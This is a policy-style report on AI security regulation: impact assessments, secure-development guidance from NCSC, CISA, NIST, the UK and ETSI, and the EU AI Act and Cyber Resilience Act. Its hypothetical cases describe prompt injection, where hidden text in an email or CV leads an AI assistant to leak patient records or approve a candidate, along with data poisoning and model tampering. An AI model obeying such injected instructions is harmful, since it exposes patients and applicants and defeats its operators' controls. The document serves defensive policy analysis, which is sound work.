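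Patients, staff and outside security researchers would comment on the draft. A nurse might point out that relatives often write for elderly patients from their own email addresses. The identity check would reject those messages, and busy staff would soon find a way around it. Professional testers could easily miss this problem because it comes from how the hospital works. The hospital would have to respond to the nurse's comment in the final version.

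For follow-up, the hospital would publish the number of wrongful disclosures alongside the number it had predicted. It would repeat the attack tests whenever the supplier changed the model or the hospital gave the assistant a new tool. It would also decide in advance which results would make it limit the assistant to sorting again.

Most of the proposals would not cover this assistant. Selbst's covers police, and Katyal's is voluntary. Froomkin's is aimed mainly at data collection in public places. The AI Now framework applies to public hospitals, but an agency could reasonably decide that software for drafting emails doesn't make decisions about anyone and is therefore exempt.

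### How far the environmental comparison holds

A ski resort changes slowly after it opens, but the hospital's supplier could replace the model several times a year, and each new model might react differently to the same malicious email. Selbst noted the common criticism that an environmental statement is not updated after it is written. For the hospital, renewing the review every two years would not be enough unless product changes also triggered a renewal. Froomkin warned that if notices routinely took years, many projects would be out of date before they finished the process. An AI version would therefore have to be much quicker to write than an environmental statement, and the hospital would have to update it often.

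A bigger difference is that a security review has to account for attackers, who look for whatever the testers missed. The Forest Service may have misjudged how many deer the valley would lose to its ski resort, but no one was trying to exploit gaps in its study. The hospital's figure of 30 in 1,000 therefore depends as much on the testers' skill as on the assistant, and better attackers could do far worse damage, as Nasr and colleagues showed with published defences. The finding about the one-record limit is more dependable because, if the software works as designed, no wording in an email can make it open a second record. A security statement should probably give more space to what a system can access than to how often it resisted attack.

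Publishing the statement could help attackers. Researchers often wait for a fix before they describe a flaw in ordinary software, but prompt injection has no complete fix, so a published attack could stay useful for a long time. Katyal accepts that some details of algorithms must remain secret so that people can't game them. The hospital could publish the option it chose, the records the assistant can reach and a summary of the test results, and give the working attacks only to a regulator and trusted testers. Reisman and colleagues argue that a system's existence, its purpose and the results of an agency's assessment are unlikely to be genuine trade secrets. Readers of the summary still couldn't tell whether the tests were hard enough, so they would have to trust whoever saw the full version.

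Companies can sell most AI products without the federal permits or funding that bring private projects under NEPA. Froomkin thought that every version of the notice except the narrowest would probably need a new law, and that companies would claim a free-speech right to collect data. He replied that cities can require permits for parades, which are also speech, if the rules are suitably limited.

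Even with a new law, people might struggle to use the courts. In *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues found that American courts often do not recognise harm from algorithms as something they can remedy. Courts also focus on individuals, while the cause may lie in data about a whole population. A man wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error can sue for compensation, but he has no legal way to make anyone discard the biased training data. Metcalf and colleagues want impact assessment laws to let the public see the documents and challenge both the developer and the regulator.

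The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling and the withdrawal of the regulations that Selbst borrowed from have weakened the American model of environmental review since these proposals appeared. Anyone drafting an AI version now would do better to write the comment period and the grounds for a lawsuit into the statute.

Measuring the harm is also difficult. Hirsch told Froomkin that we can count the records that escape in a breach just as we can measure the smoke from a chimney. Froomkin disagreed because inspectors can sample air and water from outside a factory, but nobody outside a company can see how it stores and combines data. After a leak, it is often unclear who has the data or what they did with it. People have also long estimated the health costs of pollution, and Froomkin knew of nothing comparable for personal data. The Equifax breach illustrates both positions, since the figure of 143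 million people is precise but gives little idea of what any of them lost. At the hospital, ten leaked psychiatric records could do more damage than a thousand leaked appointment times.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

Without an agreed measure, the people who write an assessment have to choose one. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues studied the history of impact assessments in several fields and concluded that assessors construct "impacts" for evaluation. They also warned that organisations could choose measures that make sense internally but are too far from the harm people experience. The hospital might report the share of malicious emails its filter caught, while its patients want to know whether a stranger has read their records. In *Governing with Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Watkins and colleagues add that the outcome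 depends on when the assessment takes place and whom the organisation invites to take part.

As a remedy, Metcalf and colleagues propose defining impacts as close to the actual harm as possible, with help from the affected communities and several kinds of experts. The public comments on the hospital's draft would serve this purpose if they came early enough to change what the hospital measured.

A classroom experiment suggests that the wording of an assessment form affects what people notice. In March 2023, Johnson and Heidari divided 38 university students into teams in which each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Each team had an 80-minute class to assess an imaginary video chatbot, for either general use or job interviews. They used a form from the Canadian government, Microsoft or the US government's council of chief information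 officers.

Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, where 5 meant "very concerned", and more of them suggested specific ways to prevent harm. The new concerns often matched the form the student had used. Only the American form asked about children under 18, and several students who used it later listed children among their main concerns. The five students who added stereotyping had all used Microsoft's form.

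The forms helped students notice harms they had missed, but which harms they noticed depended partly on what each form covered. If a form never mentioned hidden instructions in email, few hospitals would probably test for them. The study was small, and Johnson and Heidari describe the numbers as suggestive. Every team used a form, so some of the change may have come from spending an hour discussing the product. The students also had no product to sell, so they did not face the pressure that matters most in a company.

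Selbst expects commercial and legal pressure to undermine assessments, at least at first. Regulators need a developer's honest cooperation because only the developer has the information and expertise to assess its system properly. But a company that wants to make money and avoid lawsuits has reason to treat the assessment as paperwork, and may even prefer not to look for problems. Metcalf and colleagues point out that a company can be liable if it fails to act on a danger it knows about, and compare this with the tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking. Selbst thinks hiring outside assessors may not help much, because they depend on the companies for work and benefit from a reputation for being friendly to them.

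Selbst still supports the assessments, which are meant to make developers think about harm early and to leave a record lawmakers can learn from. Companies may resist early reflection for years, but the record can be useful even if compliance is patchy. For instance, if a hundred hospitals described how they had connected AI assistants to patient records, a regulator could compare the designs with later breaches, even if many of the descriptions were poor. Selbst also thinks industry attitudes could gradually change, particularly if regulators ask for documents that fit the way engineers already work. Some scholars believe NEPA similarly led federal agencies to treat the environment as part of their job.

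## Guidelines for secure AI development, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, government security agencies published detailed instructions for engineers on how to build safer AI systems. Impact statements describe the harm a system might do but don't include such instructions. Much of the agencies' guidance applies older advice about ordinary software to models, training data and prompts.

### Where security by design came from

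Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of them, least privilege, gives every program and user only the access they need for the job. Another, fail-safe defaults, refuses access unless someone has explicitly granted it. Fifty years later, David C applied least privilege to AI assistants that read email.

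Microsoft turned ideas like these into a company procedure. After computer worms spread through its products in 2001, Bill Gates told staff in January 2002 to put security ahead of new features. In 2004 the company made its Security Development Lifecycle mandatory. While designing a product, engineers had to work out how someone might attack it. A security adviser reviewed the product before release, and if the adviser would not approve it, executives had to decide what to do. Microsoft was still assessing its own products, but the team that built a product could not approve it.

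In April 2023, CISA and partner agencies in several countries began a campaign to move responsibility for security from customers to software makers. They argued that too much of the burden fell on customers, who had to install patches, change default passwords and pay extra for security features. The agencies asked makers to take ownership of their customers' security, be open about flaws, and make security a priority for senior management. In November 2023, NCSC and CISA based their AI guidelines on the same principles.

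### The 2023 guidelines, stage by stage

Security agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines in November 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies expected to follow them contributed to the text. The guidelines are voluntary and mainly address "providers", meaning organisations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name.

The hospital in the previous section's invented example would be a provider if it put the assistant into service under its own name, even if another company supplied the model. The supplier would share responsibility for the hospital's security, because customers usually can't see enough of a model to judge its risks. If the supplier could not remove a risk, it should tell the hospital and explain how to use the model securely.

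In the design stage, the developer models the threats by working out who might attack the system, what they would gain, and what would happen to users and the wider society if the AI component failed or an attacker took control of it. The developer records the resulting decisions. Sensitive data makes a system a more valuable target, so an assistant that can open medical records needs a different design from one that answers questions about parking. The developer should also limit the actions the AI can trigger and make users opt in to riskier functions.

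Choosing a model is also a security decision. Some model files can contain code that runs when someone opens them, so NCSC and CISA advise developers to treat a downloaded model as untrusted code, scan it and open it in an isolated environment. An organisation that uses a model through an API sends data to the provider's computers, so it might require users to log in and confirm before they send anything sensitive. A simpler model can be the better choice because it is easier to interpret and debug.

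In the development stage, the developer tracks the system's components and where each came from. Suppliers of models, data and code libraries should meet the same standards as the organisation's other software suppliers, and the developer should have an alternative ready for anything critical. The developer also keeps an inventory that includes prompts and logs, and makes sure it can restore a known good version. NCSC and CISA expect AI projects to take many engineering shortcuts, because development is fast and the field has few established protocols. They ask developers to record and manage those shortcuts from the start.

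The documentation should cover the sources of the training data, the system's intended use, the ways it might fail, and cryptographic hashes of the files. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a different hash, so a customer can calculate the hash of its own copy and compare it with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer calculated the hash, but it doesn't show that the model was sound at that point, because a model trained on poisoned data would also match its published hash.

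In the deployment stage, the developer protects the weights against direct theft with ordinary security measures. It also monitors the interface customers use to query the model, because an attacker may try to reconstruct the model or its training data from the answers. The developer should assume that security incidents will happen, plan for them, and keep offline backups of critical files. It should also give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. In 2023 the US State Department discovered a break-in to its Microsoft email because it had paid for more detailed logs, which many other customers did not have.

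Under the same stage's rule on pre-deployment review, developers should release a model or system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", such as benchmarking and red teaming, and should tell users about known limitations. Ideally, the most secure setting is the only one available.

Once the system is in use, the developer monitors it for sudden and gradual changes in behaviour, logs what users enter, and installs updates automatically by default. A log of everything patients have typed is a target for theft, so developers have to protect logs as sensitive data. An automatic update may fix a known vulnerability quickly but also introduce a new one. NCSC and CISA suggest letting customers try a new model in advance and offering numbered versions through the API. They also want developers to give outside researchers permission to look for flaws and report them.

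### From advice to requirements

Much of this advice depends on words such as "appropriate", which leave an auditor little to check. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) gives more specific instructions. It extends NIST's existing framework for ordinary software. President Biden ordered the work in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still uses the document as a basis for later guidance.

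The document divides each broad practice into tasks, gives each task a high, medium or low priority, and adds recommendations specific to AI. The older framework had no practice for training data, so Booth and colleagues added one. They recommend that developers check data for signs of poisoning before using it, verify where it came from, and record which data has no known origin.

The advice on weights is that developers should store them separately from the training data, allow only indirect access to them, and consider preventing all human access. Other suggested measures include encryption, requiring several people to approve an action, and using computers with no connection to outside networks. Developers should also decide in advance what would make them stop using a model or go back to an earlier version.

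A reviewer could check many of these points by asking who can open the weights or when the developer last tested the model. Booth and colleagues also recommend setting up development tools to record evidence automatically, such as where a dataset came from and whether anyone has changed it.

However, Booth and colleagues describe the document as a starting point and "not a checklist". Organisations may leave out practices after weighing risk, cost and feasibility. The document does not cover deployment and operation. They also acknowledge that, although engineers can track every change to source code, they can't yet track everything in data collection and training that shaped the final weights. The document asks developers to record these gaps.

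The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, end of life, in which the organisation securely deletes data and configuration details. As in formal standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Because the Code is voluntary, even the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it.

The Code says who has to do what, and sometimes why. For example, developers must document how they obtained public data, because they often find poisoned data only after training, if at all. They should note at least the web address and date of each page. If researchers later discovered that someone had tampered with a medical website for one week in March, a developer with such a record could check whether it had copied the site that week.

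If developers can't resolve a threat, they must tell the organisations that run the system, which must then tell the users. Prompt injection is one such threat, so a hospital that followed the Code would have to warn its staff that a malicious email might mislead the AI assistant.

The government also commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, gives examples for four kinds of organisation:

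- one that builds a chatbot on a rented model, such as a hospital that offers general health advice and appointments
- a software company that adapts an existing model to detect fraud
- a company that develops a large model and sells access to it
- a small organisation that develops a language model for a specialised use and may release it openly

The guide clarifies some of the Code's terms but leaves a lot of room for judgment. For example, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. Organisations may also meet a requirement in ways the guide doesn't mention. Sotiropoulos left out tests for verifying that an organisation has met each requirement, because standards bodies have their own process for writing them.

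The UK government planned from the start to take the Code to ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI (2025) published a first version that April, expanding the 13 principles into 72 that an organisation can track. In December, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) turned this version into a full European standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

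Other agencies have written guidance. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a framework in 2023 for national authorities and for organisations that build or use AI. Germany's cybersecurity agency has a catalogue of criteria for evaluating AI cloud services. Singapore's cybersecurity agency issued guidelines and a companion guide in October 2024. American agencies and their partners published guidance on deploying AI systems in April 2024. NIST published a document three months later that does not cover deployment.

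### The testing requirement in four documents

The rule on testing before release became firmer between 2023 and 2025, but the test itself did not become much clearer.

| Document | What it asks for | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA, 2023 | Release only after a suitable security evaluation | A statement to users of known limitations | The developer |
| Booth and colleagues, 2024 | Test all models under the developer's own policy, and retest after retraining or adding data sources | Written results, including problems found and recommended fixes | The developer, though a contract can require it to attest to the buyer |
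| UK government, January 2025 | Developers "shall" test what they release, and operators "shall" test before use | Developers "should" share their findings with operators | The developer and operator, who "should" use independent testers |
| ETSI, December 2025 | Almost the same wording as the UK Code | The same | The same, with a separate specification for assessing conformity |

The largest change is that the organisation using the system has to test it as well. A hospital and its supplier, for example, may find different problems, because the supplier knows the model and the hospital knows which records and email accounts the system can reach. Under the UK Code and the European standard, the hospital would also have to repeat evaluations of a released model before using it.

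Both documents have six provisions under the principle on testing, but only two are requirements. The documents recommend, but do not require, using independent testers and checking whether someone could reconstruct the training data from the model's answers. A separate provision likewise only recommends a new round of security tests after a major update. An organisation could therefore meet every requirement without having an outsider examine its system, and could later replace the model without retesting it under that provision.

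None of the four documents sets a passing score or specifies how skilled the attackers in a test should be. Claude Fable 5.1 did far better against a fixed set of attacks than against an attacker trained on the test scenarios, yet a developer could correctly claim to have tested the model after running either test.

The documents also focus on attacks against AI systems and contain little about testing a model's ability to attack others. Sotiropoulos excludes misuse from the guide's scope, although he notes that measures such as limits on the number of queries may reduce it. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cybersecurity capabilities, and concluded that these capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them.

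ETSI published the European standard before the specification for evaluating AI systems against it was complete. The standard refers readers to that specification, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association.

In the same month, ETSI (2026) published a method for continuous, automated assessment, because it considers a single audit insufficient for a system that keeps changing. The method would suit the hospital's frequently updated assistant. But automated checks can only measure what someone has defined in advance, so they still depend on a good test of resistance to attack.

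Even a complete set of checks would not give anyone the power to stop a release, though a buyer comes closest to having it. Booth and colleagues suggest that a buyer and a developer could specify in a contract who carries out each practice and how each will show it has done so. A large customer could then refuse a product that arrived without the agreed evidence, but a small one might have to accept what the developer offered.

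### Adapting more of cybersecurity to frontier models

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes adapting much more of cybersecurity practice to the most capable models. It starts from defence in depth, the principle of using several layers of protection so that security doesn't depend on any single one. The proposal first appeared in October 2023, a month before the 18-country guidelines, and again in 2024.

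Their example is a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One began its detonation process. Of its four safety mechanisms, the fall disengaged one and the break-up disabled two others. The fourth, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented an explosion.

The accident supports having many layers, but it also shows that one event can disable several at once. Similarly, if an AI system's three filters were all trained on the same collection of attacks, a new kind of attack might pass through all of them. Ee and colleagues therefore recommend independent measures. For the hospital, ordinary software that opens only one patient's record would probably add more protection than a second filter.

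Ee and colleagues describe three ways for a developer to look for missing layers of defence, including a functional approach and a lifecycle approach. In the functional approach, the developer lists the jobs the organisation must do, such as guarding against dishonest employees, and checks that each produces the intended result. This helps against unknown threats but makes it hard to decide what is most urgent. The lifecycle approach assigns safety and security work to each stage of development, as NCSC and CISA did. It encourages developers to deal with problems early but can miss jobs that don't belong to any one stage.

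A threat-based approach catalogues the methods attackers use. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Ee and colleagues wanted to expand it and to add a catalogue of ways to use AI models to attack other targets, a subject most secure-development guidance leaves out. They warned that such a catalogue could help attackers and suggested that its owners consider restricting access. The approach covers only intentional harm, not accidents.

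Applying the functional and lifecycle approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 revealed considerable gaps. Among other things, the commitments didn't include a pre-deployment review tied to the results of a risk assessment, or arrangements for monitoring models and responding to incidents after release. A company could therefore test a model as promised without first deciding which results would delay its release.

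Ee and colleagues recommended starting with the functional approach, because NIST had already done the most work on it. They also asked for a detailed catalogue of security measures for frontier AI. They found no AI equivalent of NIST's catalogue for ordinary computer systems, which lists about 1,000 measures, known as controls, in 20 groups.

NIST began to fill this gap in August 2025 with a concept paper on adapting its controls to AI. It planned separate versions for language model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. As of October 20, 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only the concept paper and an annotated outline of the predictive AI version. The page's title reflects a September 2026 executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial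 Intelligence".

The version for developers could link NIST's general controls to the practices that Booth and colleagues recommend. NIST (2025) described that link as useful but dependent on resources. The agency has also asked the public how to measure and improve the security of AI agents, according to Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity, solicits public comment*. Meanwhile, companies have been selling agents that can send email and make purchases, so they have had to choose their own controls.

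### Evidence of adoption and effect

There is more evidence that organisations support the guidance than that they follow it. The British government's 2024 consultation on its Code received 123 responses, mostly from organisations. The department responsible, DSIT, reports in its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* that 80% supported the plan for a voluntary code and a global standard. Support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures measure agreement with a proposal, and people who respond to a consultation on AI security are likely to care about it more than most.

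*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping the commitments they made starting in 2023. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. For model weight security, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing would also score zero, so these scores show how little outsiders can verify and may understate the actual protection.

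Some developers follow parts of the guidance. OpenAI's encryption of its model checkpoints, for example, is close to what Booth and colleagues recommend. But OpenAI has commercial reasons to prevent theft, so the encryption is weak evidence that the guidance changed anything. Better evidence would be a developer adopting a measure that costs it money and mainly protects other people, such as providing free audit logs or delaying a release.

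Government agencies have also had trouble with the guidance. In a 2025 survey of 23 civilian agencies, GAO found that 20 used AI or planned to, according to BABL AI's summary, *GAO Report*. The summary also describes inconsistent use of federal guidance and concerns about agencies' readiness for AI security threats. In separate work on privacy, GAO examined whether the White House budget office's AI guidance addressed ten selected challenges, and recommended updating the guidance or sharing more information to address them fully.

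In May 2024, 68 companies signed a CISA pledge on ordinary software, promising to make progress within a year on seven goals, such as wider use of multi-factor authentication and fewer default passwords. The promises were specific enough for customers to ask about, but the pledge was voluntary, had no penalties, and relied on companies to assess and report their own progress.

Google's work on Android gives stronger evidence because Google measured a result. Its engineers began writing more new code in languages that prevent most memory errors, which are programming mistakes that can let an attacker read or change data a program should protect. The share of Android's security flaws caused by memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and the number of such flaws also fell. Google didn't run a controlled experiment, but the flaws that declined were the kind these languages were meant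 to prevent.

In 2024 a US government review board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and found that the company could have prevented the email break-in that the State Department had discovered. Microsoft had made its Security Development Lifecycle mandatory two decades earlier. A company can have a thorough process for writing software and still neglect other security work, such as protecting the keys that control access to customers' accounts.

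The Android result offers AI developers only limited encouragement, because nothing rules out prompt injection in language models the way a programming language can rule out some kinds of bugs. The closest substitute is to limit what the system can reach, which the guidelines already recommend. If this advice works, organisations that give their AI systems fewer privileges should lose less data when an attack succeeds.

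None of this evidence tests that prediction, because none of it compares security incidents at organisations that follow the AI guidance with incidents at similar organisations that don't. Such a comparison is difficult because neither the UK Code nor the European standard requires organisations to report publicly that they comply. Researchers would also need to separate the effect of the guidance from that of newer models, which developers have trained to resist known attacks.

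### Policy options from the 2026 GAO report

GAO's technology assessment, published on November 20, 2026, presents 16 policy options for lawmakers, agencies, standards organisations and companies, without formally recommending any of them. Many of the options concern AI tools for defending networks. GAO found that these tools are difficult to test and that guidance on them is lacking.

Some of the options would go further than the voluntary guidelines. Organisations could test the output of AI security tools before and during use, and require a person to authorise consequential actions. Policymakers could also limit autonomous AI with unpredictable output to less important functions until it is certified. Of all the options, certification comes closest to an approval requirement, because organisations could not use the AI for important work without it. Certification would also need a trusted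 test, and GAO found no agreed criteria for one.

Another option is to harmonise cybersecurity requirements, since several of the experts GAO consulted saw fragmented regulation as a major problem. The UK Code and the European standard already use nearly the same words. NIST's framework has a different structure, so a company that sells in both Europe and the United States may have to document the same test in two ways.

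GAO proposes keeping rule-based software or a manual procedure ready in case an AI system fails or behaves unexpectedly. An organisation could do this without waiting for agreement on criteria. Booth and colleagues similarly advise organisations to consider being ready to stop using a model at any time. At the hospital, this would mean keeping enough trained staff to answer all the email without the assistant.

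## Laws that require security assessment before sale, 2021 to 2026

For most of the period since 2023, an organisation could ignore the agencies' guidance without breaking any law. Two European Union laws change this. The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, covers AI systems and models. The Cyber Resilience Act, proposed in September 2022, covers nearly all products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws for the largest AI developers. Under all five laws, most makers assess their own products. Only the EU laws require an outside body's approval before sale, and only in a few cases.

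### Duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law.

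David C described a recruiter's tool that approves a candidate because of a hidden line in a CV. That tool would be high-risk because Annex III includes software that filters job applications. The hospital's email assistant probably would not be, since Annex III doesn't list answering routine questions. The Act classifies systems by their purpose rather than by the data they can reach, even though an attacker could do more damage through the assistant.

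The maker of the CV tool would have to manage risk throughout the system's life. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the steps. The maker identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and later adds what it learns from systems in use. It must remove or reduce the risks through design as far as is technically feasible before it turns to controls for the remaining risks and to information for customers. This sequence makes security by design a legal duty, at least for risks that the design can affect.

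The maker must also test the system before sale, using measures and thresholds it has set in advance. For example, it might decide that hidden text may change the score of no more than one CV in 1,000. Ee and colleagues found no link between test results and release in the companies' voluntary commitments of 2023. But the maker chooses both the threshold and the attacks used in the test, and almost any threshold is easy to meet if the attacks are weak.

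Article 15 also sets a cybersecurity requirement that high-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The list doesn't name prompt injection, but hidden text in a CV that changes its score is clearly an attempt to alter the system's output.

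The EU AI Act requires a level of protection "appropriate" to the circumstances and the risks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) found legal shortcomings in these provisions and noted that researchers had paid them little attention. The Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. These would help, but Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed benchmark would measure resistance to attack poorly.

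### When an outside body must agree

Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the legal requirements. Article 43 determines who carries it out. Any outside assessor is a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

For the areas in Annex III other than biometrics, the maker checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, and no outsider has to review the product before it goes on sale. This applies to the CV tool and to systems that mark exams or help run a power grid. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to these areas if self-assessment works badly and enough notified bodies are available.

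Makers of biometric systems must use a notified body unless they have fully applied a harmonised standard, or common specifications that the Commission has issued in its place, in which case they can choose self-assessment instead. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, and a maker that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place. In the terms used earlier, this is a government approval requirement, although it covers very few AI products.

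AI in products such as medical devices is assessed under the procedure in the law for that product. Jacobs, Kuch and Deu argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that classifying risk this way neglects dangers specific to AI. Lifts and toys get an outside assessment because of how they have hurt people in the past, which may have little to do with how someone could attack the AI inside them.

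A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, whereas the UK Code only recommends new security tests after a major update. But a system that keeps learning can change without a new assessment if the maker described those changes in advance. A hospital supplier that swaps in a different model would find it hard to use this exception, because it could seldom have predicted the new model's behavior.

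In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to make the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for some of these outside assessments. The change covers systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office must have these systems tested before sale if they already needed an outside assessment, and it must delegate the testing to notified bodies. This will mainly affect biometric systems, because most of the eight areas need no outside assessment and the amendment excludes AI in regulated products built on a developer's own model.

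### The customer's assessment

Article 27 requires some customers to write their own fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system from Annex III, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

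If a public hospital bought the CV tool, it would have to describe how and how often it planned to use the tool, who would be affected, and what specific harm they might suffer. It would also have to explain how staff would oversee the tool and what would happen if something went wrong, including how applicants could complain. It could refer to its data protection impact assessment for anything already covered there. A private company that bought the same tool to hire accountants would not have to write any of this.

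The hospital must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. Public bodies also enter a summary in an EU database. An American environmental impact statement would give the public more, since it compares alternatives and opponents can challenge it in court. Article 27 also has no heading for security, so a hospital could complete the form without asking what a hidden line in a CV might do. Johnson and Heidari's students similarly tended to notice the harms that their forms mentioned.

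### Frontier models and the code of practice

Separate rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the developer's duties, which have applied since August 2, 2025. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on.

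A developer can use a code of practice to show that it complies, or prove it in another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the code by August 2025, while Meta had refused. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a procedure that a signatory must complete at least once before release:

1. List the systemic risks and describe how each could lead to harm. Every signatory has to consider whether the model could help with cyberattacks.
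2. Test the model, including open-ended testing for abilities nobody expected, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Compare the results with risk levels that the company has defined in advance, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails.
4. Release the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, hold it back or restrict it, add safeguards, and start again.

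The company must therefore decide in advance which results would stop a release, and keep to that decision. It defines "acceptable" itself but must justify the definition to the AI Office.

The developer must put the evidence in a Model Report, including all relevant test results, how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of the model's input and output from each test. The samples should help officials notice a weak test, such as one in which the testers acting as attackers gave up after a single attempt. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time of release, but the developer can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 working days later. The code does not require the developer to wait for the AI Office's agreement before release.

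Outside evaluators must also take part, unless the developer has shown that the model is about as safe as an existing one or has found nobody suitable despite reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). The code calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper also found that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their conclusions less reliable.

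After release, signatories also have to give some outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 working days. Without these limits, a developer could use its terms of service to silence a critical researcher.

Each developer names the attackers it intends to protect its model weights from, and the list must include outside criminals and its own employees. A model is exempt if people can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption makes sense for theft but not for tampering, because an intruder who altered an exempt model could still harm everyone who used it.

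These rules focus on whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks and whether the model itself could be stolen. Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't specifically require a general-purpose model to resist prompt injection. Article 15 requires resistance to manipulation, but only once a company has built the model into a high-risk system, and that company may know much less about the model than its developer does.

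The AI Office can evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency AICEP, the Office can enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market. The EU therefore has a notification requirement for general-purpose models, backed by a power to intervene, much like the GDPR's system for risky data processing. This power is weakest against open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

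### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, from baby monitors to operating systems, whether or not they use AI. It covers online services only where a product needs them to work, so an app that relies on an online language model is probably covered, but a chatbot that people use through a website may not be. Medical devices are exempt because they have their own rules.

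The maker must assess the cybersecurity risks of its product and use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance. The assessment must consider the product's purpose, how people can be expected to use it, and the conditions it will operate in. For high-risk AI systems, the European Commission's *Recital 77* says the assessment should also cover attacks specific to AI. The maker must ship the product with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

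The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is hard to apply to language models because prompt injection is a known weakness with no complete fix. The law defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. A maker might therefore argue that injection isn't exploitable in a product that can only open one patient's record and can't send anything. This would be much harder to argue for an assistant with full access. Regulators have not yet had to decide whether to read the law this way, but if they do, limiting privileges, as David C advises, would become a condition of sale.

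The form of assessment depends on the product's class:

| Class | Examples | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Default, about 90% of products | Photo editing software, games | The maker |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, home voice assistants | The maker if it applies a recognised standard or certificate, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls | An outside body |
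| Critical | Smart cards, smart meter gateways | A certification body if the Commission requires a certificate, otherwise as for class II |

The law entered into force on December 10, 2024. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. The main duties begin on December 11, 2027.

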